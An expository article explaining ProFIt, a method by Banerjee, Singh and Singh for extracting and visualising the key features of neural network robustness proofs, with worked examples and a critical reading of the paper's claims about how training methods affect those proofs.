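# Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks: The Work of Gagandeep Singh and Colleagues

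## What a robustness proof is and why anyone would interpret one

A robustness proof is a mathematical guarantee that a neural network will keep giving the same answer when its input changes slightly. Programs called verifiers produce these proofs automatically, as long lists of numerical bounds on the values inside the network. Reading these bounds shows that the guarantee holds but reveals very little about why. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) introduces ProFIt (Proof Interpretation Technique), a method that reduces such a proof to a few of its bounds and uses images to show which pixels affect them. Gagandeep Singh, the third author, leads the group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that developed it.

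### Classifiers and the robustness property

An image classifier takes in the brightness of each pixel as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most of what follows, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The final layer skips the nonlinear function, so the class scores are Y = WX + B, where X holds the values of the penultimate layer (the last layer of neurons before the output), W is a table of weights, and B is a list of constants. The network predicts the class with the highest score. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, the network takes in 784 numbers and produces ten scores.

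A network that classifies ordinary images well can still misclassify an image altered so slightly that a person would not notice. Attackers find these images, called adversarial examples, by searching for the small change that most lowers the correct class's score. Testing cannot rule them out, because each test checks only one altered image, and an image can be altered slightly in infinitely many ways.

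The robustness property holds around a correctly classified image if the correct class still scores highest for every image obtained by changing each pixel independently by at most ε. Banerjee and colleagues write this as CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y lists the network's class scores and C has a 1 at the correct class, a −1 at a rival class and zeros elsewhere. CᵀY is then the correct class's lead over that rival. With ten classes, the verifier has to prove nine such inequalities, one for each rival. In the MNIST experiments ε is 0.02 or 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

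### How a verifier gets its bounds

A verifier works with ranges instead of single values. It starts with the range of each pixel and uses those to compute the range of each neuron, layer by layer. In a weighted sum, the low end of an input's range contributes to the low end of the result if the weight is positive, and to the high end if the weight is negative. ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. If the low end of the range computed for CᵀY is zero or more, the verifier has proved the property, and the bounds it computed along the way are the robustness proof, also called a certificate.

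The ranges always contain every value that can really occur, so such a verifier never certifies a false property. They usually contain other values too, and this over-approximation can prevent the verifier from proving a true property. For example, a network might take a single input x between −1 and 1 and compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At most one term is positive for any x, so the sum never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic gives each term the range [0, 1] and adds them to get [0, 2], because it does not track that both terms depend on the same x. The verifier therefore returns "unknown" for the true claim that the output is at most 1.5.

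Such losses compound in a deep network. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) measured this effect incidentally in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, when they replaced tighter bounds with plain intervals in parts of several benchmark networks to save memory. The final lower bounds moved by about 5.6 in a four-layer network and by about 790 in a six-layer one.

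Most research on verifiers therefore goes into tracking dependence. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) built DeepZ, which writes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. Neurons can share these unknowns, so the shared terms can cancel when the network adds the neurons. In the example, DeepZ encloses ReLU(x) within x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and ReLU(−x) within −x/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4. The x terms cancel, so the sum lies between 0 and 1.

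The CROWN family began with *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). Its methods enclose each neuron's output between two straight lines fitted to that neuron's range, then substitute backwards through the layers until the final bound is a linear function of the pixels. Here the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1. The default verifier in the ProFIt experiments is α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (2020). It adjusts the slope of each neuron's lower line to make the final bound as tight as it can.

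All of these are incomplete, meaning they may return "unknown" on a true property. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample, commonly by splitting the problem into cases. In the example above, the output is x if x ≥ 0 and −x if x < 0, and neither exceeds 1. The number of cases can double with each neuron that could be on or off, and for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that the complete verifier α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at a time on one graphics processor. Banerjee and colleagues work mainly with incomplete verifiers because those scale further.

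A robustness proof for a small network can be very short. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, a monograph on the field, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) use a network with two inputs, x₁ in [0, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.7]. Its penultimate neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The correct class scores a + b + 0.5 and its rival scores 2a − b − 1. Interval arithmetic puts a in [0.1, 1.3] and b in [0, 0.5]. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, it gets [0.6, 2.3] and [−1.3, 1.6], which overlap, so it can't prove robustness. But the correct score minus the rival score is 1.5 − a + 2b, which the same intervals bound below by 1.5 − 1.3 + 0 = 0.2. Since this is positive, the correct class scores higher for every input in the given ranges, which completes the proof. The property is stated in terms of CᵀY so that the verifier can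 bound this difference directly.

DeepZ's method proves that the same lead is at least about 0.12. This bound is slightly weaker than the one from intervals because DeepZ's enclosure allows negative values of b, which a ReLU cannot output. The same true property of a network can therefore have several proofs with different bounds, so what someone concludes from reading a proof depends partly on the verifier.

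### Four ways of training a network

How easily a verifier succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number measuring how wrong the network's scores are on a training image. Standard training minimises the average loss on the unmodified training images, but does not directly control the scores on images close to them.

For robustness one would like to minimise the worst loss in the region around each image:

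minimise over the weights w: the average, over training images x, of max { loss(w, x′) : x′ within ε of x }

Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size, so the three robust methods in the ProFIt experiments each use a substitute for it.

Adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with an attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. The network then trains on the altered image. Since the attack may miss the worst point, the loss it finds is a lower bound on the true worst case. According to the monograph, that bound can be low even when the true maximum is high, so networks trained this way are harder to fool but often impossible to certify.

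Certified training errs in the other direction, by overestimating the loss. It runs a verifier inside the training loop and minimises the verifier's upper bound on the loss, so a low value is a guarantee. Precise verifiers are slow, and the crudest bounds can be too loose at the start of training to give a useful signal. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a compromise, CROWN-IBP, which uses fast interval bounds for the inner layers and a CROWN bound at the output. Certified training usually reduces accuracy, because the bound covers outputs the network could never produce and training penalises the network for those as well.

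COLT, introduced in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020), combines the two. A verifier computes a shape that encloses everything a given layer could output, and an attack searches that shape for the point that most increases the network's loss. The later layers train on that point while the earlier ones stay fixed, and the procedure then moves to the next layer. COLT therefore minimises the loss at points where a proof would fail, including points that no real image reaches. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Balunovic and Vechev report 78.4% accuracy and 60.5% certified robustness.

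A verifier can prove more properties for some of these networks than for others. Banerjee and colleagues ran α-CROWN on the first 500 MNIST test images. With ε at 0.1, it proved the robustness property for 191 images on a PGD-trained network, 281 on a COLT network and 473 on a CROWN-IBP network. They left out the standard network, which does not satisfy properties at that size. With ε at 0.02, it proved the property for 459 images on the standard network and 415 on the PGD network. Some of the gap may come from network size, since these are ready-made public networks and the PGD network has 1,000 neurons in its penultimate layer while the others have 100.

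### Singh's earlier work and the history of the paper

Gagandeep Singh analysed ordinary software before he turned to neural networks. He received his doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2020 under Markus Püschel and Martin Vechev, and shared that year's dissertation award from the ACM's programming languages group. His thesis, *Scalable Automated Reasoning for Programs and Deep Learning*, applies abstract interpretation to both subjects. In this framework, an analyser computes with a simple shape that encloses all the values a program could take, instead of handling the values one by one. The interval arithmetic above is its simplest form.

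The thesis produced two software systems. ELINA analyses programs, including Linux device drivers with more than 500 variables, and ERAN analyses neural networks with tens of thousands of neurons. The standard and PGD networks in the ProFIt experiments come from the ERAN project. Singh runs the FOCAL (Formally Certified Automation and Learning) Lab at Illinois, whose recent work has moved towards much larger systems. In a June 2026 keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, Singh argued that formal methods can also certify properties of language models and agents.

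The first version of the paper on interpreting proofs, Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2023), appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2023, with the method under the name SuPFEx. That summer, Banerjee and colleagues won an outstanding paper award at a workshop on formal verification held alongside ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. The full paper, with the method renamed ProFIt, appeared in 2024 at ICLR, another main machine learning conference. The monograph that Singh and colleagues published in June 2025 has a separate section on the method.

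### Why interpret a proof at all

A proof can be valid whether or not anyone can read it, so there must be a further reason to interpret one. Banerjee and colleagues draw theirs from a comparison with software. A proof that a loop eventually stops might use the fact that a counter goes down on every pass and never falls below zero. Because a programmer gave the variables their meaning, someone who knows what the counter counts can see why the loop stops, and would notice if the proof relied on something irrelevant.

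In a robustness proof, the property and each step of arithmetic are clear, but what the neurons represent is not. A line might place the 412th neuron of some layer between 0.3 and 1.9, and there is nowhere to look up what that neuron stands for. The 2023 version therefore examines whether the proofs rest on "any meaningful input features learned by the DNN" (deep neural network), such as the strokes of a digit, or on something a person would consider irrelevant.

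The usual tools for explaining networks do not answer this. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most influenced the network's answer on one image, whereas a robustness proof covers a region of infinitely many images. Banerjee and colleagues describe their method as the first for interpreting robustness proofs.

Banerjee and colleagues say they believe that a trustworthy network should be robust and that its robustness proofs should also reflect the sort of features people use. On that view, a network could pass verification and still not deserve trust. Even a reader who doubts this might want to know what the proofs depend on, and finding out requires a way to make them smaller. In the networks the researchers studied, the penultimate layer alone has between 100 and 1,000 neurons. They start with the interval that the verifier computes for each of these neurons, which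 they call a proof feature.

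## Extracting a small set of features from a proof

### From a proof to a list of intervals

To prove a robustness property, a verifier encloses all the possible values of the penultimate layer in a geometric shape with one dimension per neuron. ProFIt projects that shape onto each dimension. The resulting interval [l, u] is the neuron's proof feature, and it contains every value the neuron can take for inputs in the region.

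The penultimate layer is a convenient place to split the network because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's values, so each neuron contributes its value times a weight. Banerjee and colleagues take this idea from Wong and colleagues, who used it to explain single predictions and found that ten or fewer penultimate neurons could maintain a network's accuracy.

The intervals leave out how the neurons depend on shared inputs, which is part of the proof. In the earlier example of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), DeepZ's interval for each of the two neurons is [−0.5, 1]. Adding these gives [−1, 2], which is much wider than the [0, 1] that DeepZ proves by tracking the shared x. ProFIt therefore uses the intervals only to rank the neurons, and runs the verifier again to check whether a selection of them is still enough to prove the property.

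The intervals depend on the verifier, so Singh and colleagues describe their goal as finding the important features of a given proof rather than those that make the network safe.

### Pruning and sufficiency

To prune a proof feature, ProFIt sets the neuron's outgoing weights to zero, so the class scores no longer depend on it. A set of proof features is sufficient if the same verifier still proves the property after ProFIt prunes all the others.

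In symbols, let W[:,i] be the column of weights leaving neuron i. Then cᵢ = CᵀW[:,i] is the neuron's weight in the correct class's score minus its weight in the rival's score, or its net weight for short. If ProFIt keeps only the neurons in a set S, the correct class's lead becomes

CᵀB + the sum of cᵢxᵢ over the neurons i in S

where xᵢ is the neuron's value. The verifier computes a lower bound Λ(S) on this lead, and S is sufficient if Λ(S) ≥ 0. Pruning changes only the last layer, so the verifier can reuse its bounds for all the earlier ones. This makes each check much cheaper than a fresh proof.

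ProFIt treats a set of features as insufficient when the verifier returns "unknown", so a set can be judged insufficient just because the verifier is imprecise. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, face the same problem when they search for small sets of pixels that determine a prediction. They put the pixels for which the verifier gives no definite result in a separate group of unknowns.

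If ProFIt pruned every neuron, the lead would be the constant CᵀB. When that constant is zero or more, the verifier can prove the property without any neurons. The ICLR paper rules this out by requiring a sufficient set to be non-empty, which conflicts with the monograph, where the empty set is sufficient by definition. The empty set also shows why small size can't be the only goal. Banerjee and colleagues originally looked for the smallest sufficient set, reasoning that everything in it must be essential. In the ICLR version, they instead look for a small sufficient set that also keeps the important features.

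### From importance to priority

The importance of a feature is how far the verifier's bound moves when ProFIt prunes it. For feature i in a sufficient set S, this is

Δ(i, S) = |Λ(S) − Λ(S without i)|

Δ(i, S) can depend on which other features are in S. To get one number per feature, Banerjee and colleagues take the largest Δ(i, S) over all sufficient sets that contain i. Computing this directly is infeasible for a realistic network, because a layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets and checking whether each one is sufficient takes a run of the verifier.

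They replace the exact value with an upper bound that is easy to compute. Pruning neuron i removes the term cᵢxᵢ from the lead. At any point of the verifier's shape, this changes the lead by |cᵢxᵢ|, so the minimum over the shape cannot move by more than the largest value of |cᵢxᵢ|. Since xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, that value is at most

priority(i) = |CᵀW[:,i]| · max(|lᵢ|, |uᵢ|)

The formula no longer contains the set S, so one run of the verifier gives all the intervals needed. After that, each neuron takes one multiplication.

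The drawback is that the priority can be far too high. Suppose a neuron has net weight 1 and interval [0, 10]. Its priority is 10, but the lowest value it can contribute is 0, so under plain interval arithmetic, pruning it would not change the bound.

### The halving search

ProFIt could now prune features one at a time, starting from the lowest priority, but that could take as many checks as there are neurons. It halves the list instead. It keeps a retained set, which starts empty, and a list of candidates, which starts with every feature. Then it repeats the following steps:

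1. Take the half of the candidates with the highest priorities.
2. Check whether the retained set plus this half is sufficient.
3. If it is, discard the lower half and continue with the upper half as the candidates.
4. If it isn't, move the upper half into the retained set and continue with the lower half as the candidates.

The published pseudocode stops when no candidates remain, but does not specify how to halve a list of one. If half of one rounds down to zero, ProFIt checks the retained set alone, and if that check fails, the candidate remains in the list. If it rounds up to one, the check succeeds, but the candidate still remains in the list. Either way, the loop can run forever. The missing rule is to keep the last candidate if the retained set fails without it, and drop it otherwise.

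The last candidate always stays. If the retained set isn't empty, it has already failed a check, because its latest members were added when that check failed. If it is empty, the last candidate must stay because a sufficient set has at least one feature by definition.

Every set that ProFIt checks consists of the k highest-priority features for some k, so the procedure is a binary search for a good place to cut the ranked list.

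### A worked example

Consider a network with four penultimate neurons, a bias CᵀB of −0.3, and a verifier that uses interval arithmetic in the last layer.

| Neuron | Net weight | Interval | Priority | Lowest contribution to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | [2, 3] | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | [1, 2.5] | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | [1, 1.6] | 1.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | [0, 0.4] | 0.2 | 0 |

The bound on the full network is −0.3 + 2 − 2.5 + 1 + 0 = 0.2, which proves the property.

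ProFIt first checks neurons 1 and 2, which have the highest priorities. The bound is −0.3 + 2 − 2.5 = −0.8, so the check fails and ProFIt retains both neurons. Adding neuron 3 raises the bound to 0.2, so the check passes and ProFIt discards neuron 4. Since the check failed with only neurons 1 and 2, ProFIt also keeps neuron 3 and returns {1, 2, 3}.

Yet neuron 1 alone, which the search never tested, gives −0.3 + 2 = 1.7, a much larger margin than the full network's. Binary search works well when adding features can only help, because then a failure at k = 2 rules out k = 1. Here adding neuron 2 hurts, so {1} passes, {1, 2} fails and {1, 2, 3} passes.

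Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study the general form of this problem in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They search for circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, and call a test of a circuit monotonic if adding components never turns a pass into a failure. If the test is not monotonic, binary search guarantees only what they call a quasi-minimal circuit, in which at least one component is indispensable. ProFIt's answer is only quasi-minimal, since removing neuron 3 breaks the proof but removing neuron 2 raises the bound to 2.7.

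Pruning one feature at a time from the bottom of the list would produce a smaller set. It would discard 4, keep 3, then discard 2 and 1, and return {3}, with a bound of 0.7. So {1} and {3} are both sufficient but share no features, which means that no single sufficient set can be taken as the features on which the proof depends.

### Priority ignores sign

Neuron 2 has a negative net weight, so it lowers the correct class's lead. ProFIt kept it because pruning it would change the bound by a large amount, and the absolute value in the definition treats increases and decreases alike. ProFIt then had to keep neuron 3 to make up the loss from neuron 2.

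The search would still return {1, 2, 3} if it used exact importance. With interval arithmetic, pruning a neuron moves the bound by the absolute value of its lowest contribution, so the exact values for neurons 1 to 4 are 2, 2.5, 1 and 0, and neuron 2 ranks first. Ranking by the signed contribution would give the order 1, 3, 4, 2, and the search would return {1}.

Ignoring the sign has some merit. Banerjee and colleagues want the extracted set to approximate the original bound as well as prove the property. The set {1, 2, 3} reproduces the bound of 0.2 exactly, while {1} overstates it by 1.5. A reader may also want to know which features lower the bound.

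Treating every retained feature as a reason for the network's robustness can be misleading. If the intervals of neurons 1 and 2 were [2.8, 2.9] and [1, 3], neuron 2 would have the highest priority despite its negative net weight, and the verifier would still prove the property, with a bound of 0.5. An image of the pixels neuron 2 responds to would then show evidence for the wrong class. Banerjee and colleagues do not report how often the features they extract have negative net weights.

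### A sufficient set proves something about a different network

Pruning a neuron changes the function that the network computes, whereas removing an unused lemma from an ordinary mathematical proof leaves a proof of the same theorem. With only neuron 1 left, the lead is x₁ − 0.3, and the bound of 1.7 applies to that smaller network.

The property can be provable using only the extracted features even when it is not provable for the full network. If neuron 2's interval were [1, 4], the bound on the full network would drop to −1.3, and the network might misclassify some inputs in the region. Keeping only neuron 1 would still give a bound of 1.7. ProFIt therefore runs the verifier on the original network first and stops if it cannot prove the property, so the guarantee for that network always comes from the full proof rather than the extracted set.

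Hadad and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the reduced network's output to stay within a chosen tolerance of the original's throughout the region. If we apply this test to the lead in the example, {1, 2, 3} stays within 0.2 of the original, while {1} can be off by as much as 1.5. So {1, 2, 3} is more faithful to the original, even though it looked wasteful by ProFIt's criterion.

Hadad and colleagues also note a standard criticism of replacing a neuron's output with zero: the rest of the network may never have received that value in training. In the example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 do not output zero anywhere in the region.

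### What the theorems guarantee

Banerjee and colleagues prove that ProFIt's output is always sufficient. At the start, the retained features and the remaining candidates together include every feature, and they pass the verifier's test. They still pass after each check, because a successful check leaves a combination that has just passed and a failed check only moves features from one group to the other. When no candidates remain, the retained features must therefore pass by themselves.

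They also bound its size. Pruning a feature moves the verifier's bound by at most its priority, so ProFIt can safely discard low-priority features as long as their priorities add up to no more than the original bound Λ. If P is the highest priority, d the number of neurons and z the number of features with priority zero, the result has at most

d − z − ⌊Λ/P⌋

features, where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example this is 4 − 0 − ⌊0.2/3⌋ = 4, which excludes nothing. The formula is loose on real networks too. In the first version of the paper, which used DeepZ, Banerjee and colleagues computed an average limit of 218.02 features for the PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.02. The sets they actually found had 5.57 on average. The theorem does not explain why the sets are so small, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

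Finally, ProFIt is guaranteed to need at most ⌈log₂ d⌉ + 1 checks, after one full run of the verifier to compute the intervals. For 1,000 neurons, that is 11 checks.

### How small the sets are

The ICLR experiments use the α-CROWN verifier on the first 500 test images of each data set. For comparison, Banerjee and colleagues ran the same search with features ranked randomly and with features ranked by the gradient of the verifier's output, meaning how quickly the output changes with each feature. Near the output layer, this gradient is roughly the size of the net weight and doesn't take the interval into account. The counts exclude neurons whose interval is [0, 0], since pruning them has no effect.

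| Data and ε | Training | Neurons | Random (mean) | Gradient (mean) | ProFIt (mean) | Proofs with at most 5 features (ProFIt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | Standard | 100 | 20.31 | 5.25 | 1.96 | 449 of 459 |
| | PGD | 1,000 | 93.29 | 13.73 | 6.02 | 315 of 415 |
| | COLT | 100 | 14.45 | 5.43 | 3.46 | 401 of 480 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 100 | 9.51 | 6.73 | 6.16 | 240 of 482 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 1,000 | 162.39 | 35.79 | 3.29 | 131 of 191 |
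| | COLT | 100 | 29.57 | 12.22 | 3.16 | 240 of 281 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 100 | 10.09 | 7.36 | 6.23 | 232 of 473 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.2/255 | Standard | 100 | 30.36 | 18.28 | 11.12 | 127 of 277 |
| | PGD | 100 | 31.22 | 16.58 | 9.74 | 173 of 298 |
| | COLT | 250 | 30.10 | 18.13 | 9.03 | 170 of 267 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 256 | 7.96 | 7.49 | 5.30 | 172 of 265 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 100 | 39.57 | 24.46 | 6.19 | 122 of 173 |
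| | COLT | 250 | 34.64 | 23.25 | 7.76 | 146 of 229 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 256 | 9.41 | 9.21 | 5.10 | 140 of 206 |

ProFIt's ranking gives the smallest average in every row. On the PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.02, the random order needs an average of 93.29 features out of 1,000 neurons, the gradient order 13.73 and ProFIt's order 6.02. But for 51 of the 415 images on that network, ProFIt returned more than ten features.

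The ranking matters much less for the networks trained with CROWN-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.2/255, even a random order needs only 7.96 of 256 neurons, so a better order can't reduce that number by much.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested the ranking without the search. They kept the top 2 to 20 features under each of the three orders and pruned the rest. ProFIt's order preserved more of the proofs and kept the verifier's output closer to its original value. These comparisons show that ProFIt's priority ranks features better than the alternatives, but they don't measure how close the feature sets are to the smallest possible size.

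The number of features does not vary consistently with the training method. On MNIST at ε = 0.02, the CROWN-IBP network needs 6.16 features on average and the standard network 1.96. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller ε, the order reverses, with 5.30 for CROWN-IBP and 11.12 for standard training. The paper's best-known finding is that proofs for networks with certified training rely on fewer spurious input features. This must refer to the pixels the neurons respond to rather than the number of neurons, since on MNIST the certified network uses about three times as many neurons as the standard one.

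### Whether the choice of verifier matters

Proof features depend on the verifier, so a different verifier might have selected different neurons. Banerjee and colleagues checked this by comparing the rankings from DeepZ and α-CROWN on the same properties. The top feature was the same in at least 97% of cases for every network and both values of ε.

Agreement drops as more of the top features are compared. The lowest figures come from the CROWN-IBP network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, where the top five features matched in 88.3% of cases and the top ten in 80.26%. In an earlier comparison of DeepZ with plain interval arithmetic, Banerjee and colleagues found that the top feature always matched for the COLT network on MNIST, but the complete extracted sets were identical in only 82.05% of cases.

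These comparisons include only properties that both verifiers can prove. With the COLT network at ε = 0.1, α-CROWN proved the property for 56.2% of the images and DeepZ for 43.0%. The comparison therefore omits the images for which only α-CROWN was precise enough to prove the property.

The formula for priority also makes high agreement likely. The net weight comes from the network and is the same for every verifier. The verifier affects priority only through the end of the interval that is further from zero. Two verifiers can therefore compute their bounds in quite different ways and still rank the neurons alike, provided the sizes of these outer ends stay in roughly the same proportions across neurons. The 97% figure is good evidence that the choice of top neuron does not depend on the verifier, but much weaker evidence that the proofs themselves are similar.

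## Mapping the features to pixels and comparing trained networks

Banerjee and colleagues draw a gradient map to see what the neuron behind a proof feature responds to. The map is an image the size of the input, in which each pixel's shade shows how strongly the feature responds to that pixel. Their main finding comes from comparing these maps across networks trained in different ways. They have used two methods to compute the maps, and the finding's reliability depends partly on the method.

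### Two ways to compute a map

In the January 2023 version, Banerjee and colleagues used ordinary gradients. They drew 100 random images from the input region, computed how fast the neuron's value changes as each pixel gets brighter, and averaged the results across the images. They processed the results only by scaling and clipping them for display. They used 500 images for the workshop version that summer.

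This calculation never uses the verifier's bounds. The proof determines which neuron to look at, and the map then describes the neuron itself. For the ICLR version, Banerjee and colleagues introduced a formula that does use the bounds. Both ends of the interval [l, u] depend on the lowest and highest brightness the verifier allows for each pixel, xᵢ − εᵢ and xᵢ + εᵢ. For most incomplete verifiers this dependence is differentiable, so the map can show

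½ · (∂l/∂εᵢ + ∂u/∂εᵢ)

which is how fast the midpoint of the interval moves as pixel i gets more room to vary. They keep the sampling method for verifiers that cannot be differentiated.

A neuron that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + b) shows an odd consequence of the new formula when both pixels have brightness 0.5 and may change by 0.1. The table gives both maps for three values of the constant b, listing pixel 1 first.

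| b | Range before ReLU | Proof feature | Midpoint map | Sampled map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1.2, 1.8] | [1.2, 1.8] | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| −0.4 | [−0.2, 0.4] | [0, 0.4] | 1, 0.5 | 1.5, −0.75 |
| −3 | [−2.8, −2.2] | [0, 0] | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With b = 1, the neuron is on for every image in the region. Letting pixel 1 vary by an extra 0.01 lowers l by 0.02 and raises u by 0.02, so the midpoint stays at 1.5. The midpoint map is therefore blank, even though the neuron responds strongly to both pixels. With b = −0.4, the ReLU keeps the lower end at zero while the upper end still moves, so the midpoint changes and the pixels appear on the map.

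The same cancellation happens in a deep network. A ReLU is stable if it stays on or stays off throughout the region. If every path from a pixel to the neuron passes only through stable ReLUs, that pixel is blank in the midpoint map, however much it affects the neuron. This follows from the printed formula, but the released code may compute the maps differently. Subtracting the two derivatives instead of adding them would avoid the problem, because the difference measures how fast the interval widens. It would give 2 and 1 in the first row of the table.

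The ICLR appendix includes a completely white map for a low-priority feature of the COLT network on MNIST. Banerjee and colleagues take this to mean that the feature carries no relevant information about the input. That is correct if the neuron is always off, but a neuron that is always on could produce the same white image and still contribute a great deal to the proof.

The best evidence against this objection is that the sampled maps, which don't have the problem, led to the same conclusions. The closest comparison is the workshop version, which has the same verifier and the same counts of proof features as the ICLR paper and describes the differences between training methods in almost the same words. Enlarging the region provides a weaker check. Fewer ReLUs stay stable in a larger region, so the maps should fill in if stable ReLUs caused most of the empty space. But Banerjee and colleagues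 report that the maps look similar when ε is five times as large on MNIST and ten times as large on CIFAR-10. So the cancellation probably didn't create the pattern, though it could exaggerate it in the ICLR images.

### What the maps show

The main comparison uses the top feature, meaning the one with the highest priority, on selected test images from different classes. Banerjee and colleagues count a pixel as meaningful if it belongs to the object and as spurious if it belongs to the background. They report the same pattern for MNIST and CIFAR-10:

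- On the standard networks, the top feature responds to parts of the object and also to several areas of background.
- On the PGD networks, it responds to less of the background.
- On the CROWN-IBP networks, most of the background is gone, but so are some parts of the object.
- On the COLT networks, the object stands out and much of the background is gone.

They conclude that the more a training method pushes for robustness, the more selective the proofs become about the pixels they rely on.

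Part of this was already known for single predictions. According to Banerjee and colleagues, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) found that standard networks gain accuracy from spurious features and are easier to attack as a result. Adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can recognise, and lose some accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues examined whether proofs differ in the same way, and added certified and combined training to the comparison.

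It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the standard and PGD networks has to do with the proofs. The sampled map is an average of ordinary gradients over nearly identical images. If PGD training makes a network's gradients cleaner in general, the maps of its penultimate neurons should look cleaner even without a proof. The proof's contribution is the choice of neuron. A direct test would compare the top feature with penultimate neurons chosen for some other reason, such as their effect on a single prediction. The closest comparison in the papers is between high-priority and low-priority features on the COLT network for MNIST, where the low-priority maps look noisier.

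### How the claim changed between versions

The claim about certified training has changed since January 2023, though the evidence has stayed much the same. In the first abstract, Banerjee and colleagues wrote that proofs for these networks "filter out even the semantically meaningful features", while proofs for standard networks "rely on spurious input features". The ICLR abstract qualifies both claims. Standard networks now rely "more" on spurious features, and certified training removes a larger number of them than adversarial training, "sometimes" along with meaningful ones. COLT, described as the most effective method in the first abstract, tends towards "the middle ground" in the ICLR one.

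In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues still make the stronger claim that proofs for certified networks "do not rely on any spurious features". This isn't based on new experiments, since almost the same statement appears in the introductions to all three versions of the paper. But the results sections of all three report that CROWN-IBP filters out "most" of the spurious features. "Most" is the better description, because it comes from the passage that describes the images.

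### The controls

The public networks differ in size as well as training, so Banerjee and colleagues also compared standard, COLT and CROWN-IBP networks with identical architectures on MNIST. They saw the same differences. They did not include a PGD network in this check or repeat it on CIFAR-10.

They also compared MNIST networks trained with PGD and COLT at two perturbation sizes, ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. The top feature responded to fewer pixels on the networks trained at 0.3. This fits their conclusion that robust training makes proofs more selective, but they report only that the feature filters out more input features, not whether those belong to the object or the background. A network that responded to fewer object and background pixels alike would give the same result.

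Changing the verifier made little difference to the maps, as with the rankings. The maps from CROWN resembled those from α-CROWN. On the PGD and COLT networks for MNIST, with ε at 0.02, even the complete verifier α,β-CROWN gave the same top feature as α-CROWN in at least 99.7% of cases.

The most informative control gave an unfavourable result. It used SABR, a newer certified training method that Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023. SABR uses an attack to find a damaging point in the input region, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that point. According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, this answers a common criticism of interval bounds, that they regularise a network too strongly. Regularising a network means restricting its weights during training, which usually makes it fit the data less closely.

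On CIFAR-10, the SABR network's map picked out meaningful parts of the image and left out the background. On MNIST, Banerjee and colleagues concede that the map "is not human-aligned". They suggest that the SABR networks for MNIST may be over-regularised to reach high robust accuracy.

That explanation is possible but a little awkward, because SABR was designed to regularise less than plain interval training. When Mao and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with ε at 0.1, SABR reached 99.08% accuracy and 98.40% certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verifier proves robustness. CROWN-IBP reached 98.94% and 98.21%. The ProFIt experiments used different networks, so the SABR network with the odd map may have been worse, but nothing in these figures suggests that SABR has to damage a network on MNIST. The simpler reading is that a network can be accurate and provably robust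 while its top feature responds to pixels that make little sense to a person. If so, the pattern across the four original methods doesn't extend to certified training in general.

### Whether background pixels are spurious

In machine learning, a spurious feature is usually one that predicts the right answer in the training data for a reason that won't hold elsewhere. Background pixels in a photograph, such as the grass around a cow, can be spurious in this sense. Calling background pixels spurious is harder to justify for handwritten digits. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, which are background, so a neuron that responds to ink in those gaps is detecting what separates the two digits.

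Such pixels should matter even more in a robustness proof, because the property allows every background pixel to become slightly brighter, and the proof has to show that this won't raise a rival class above the correct one. Priority ignores sign, so the top feature may also count against the correct class, and the map doesn't show when it does. If the top feature for an image of a 3 is a neuron that detects an 8, it would probably respond to the gaps. Some of the background in the standard network's maps may therefore be relevant evidence that Banerjee and colleagues classify as spurious.

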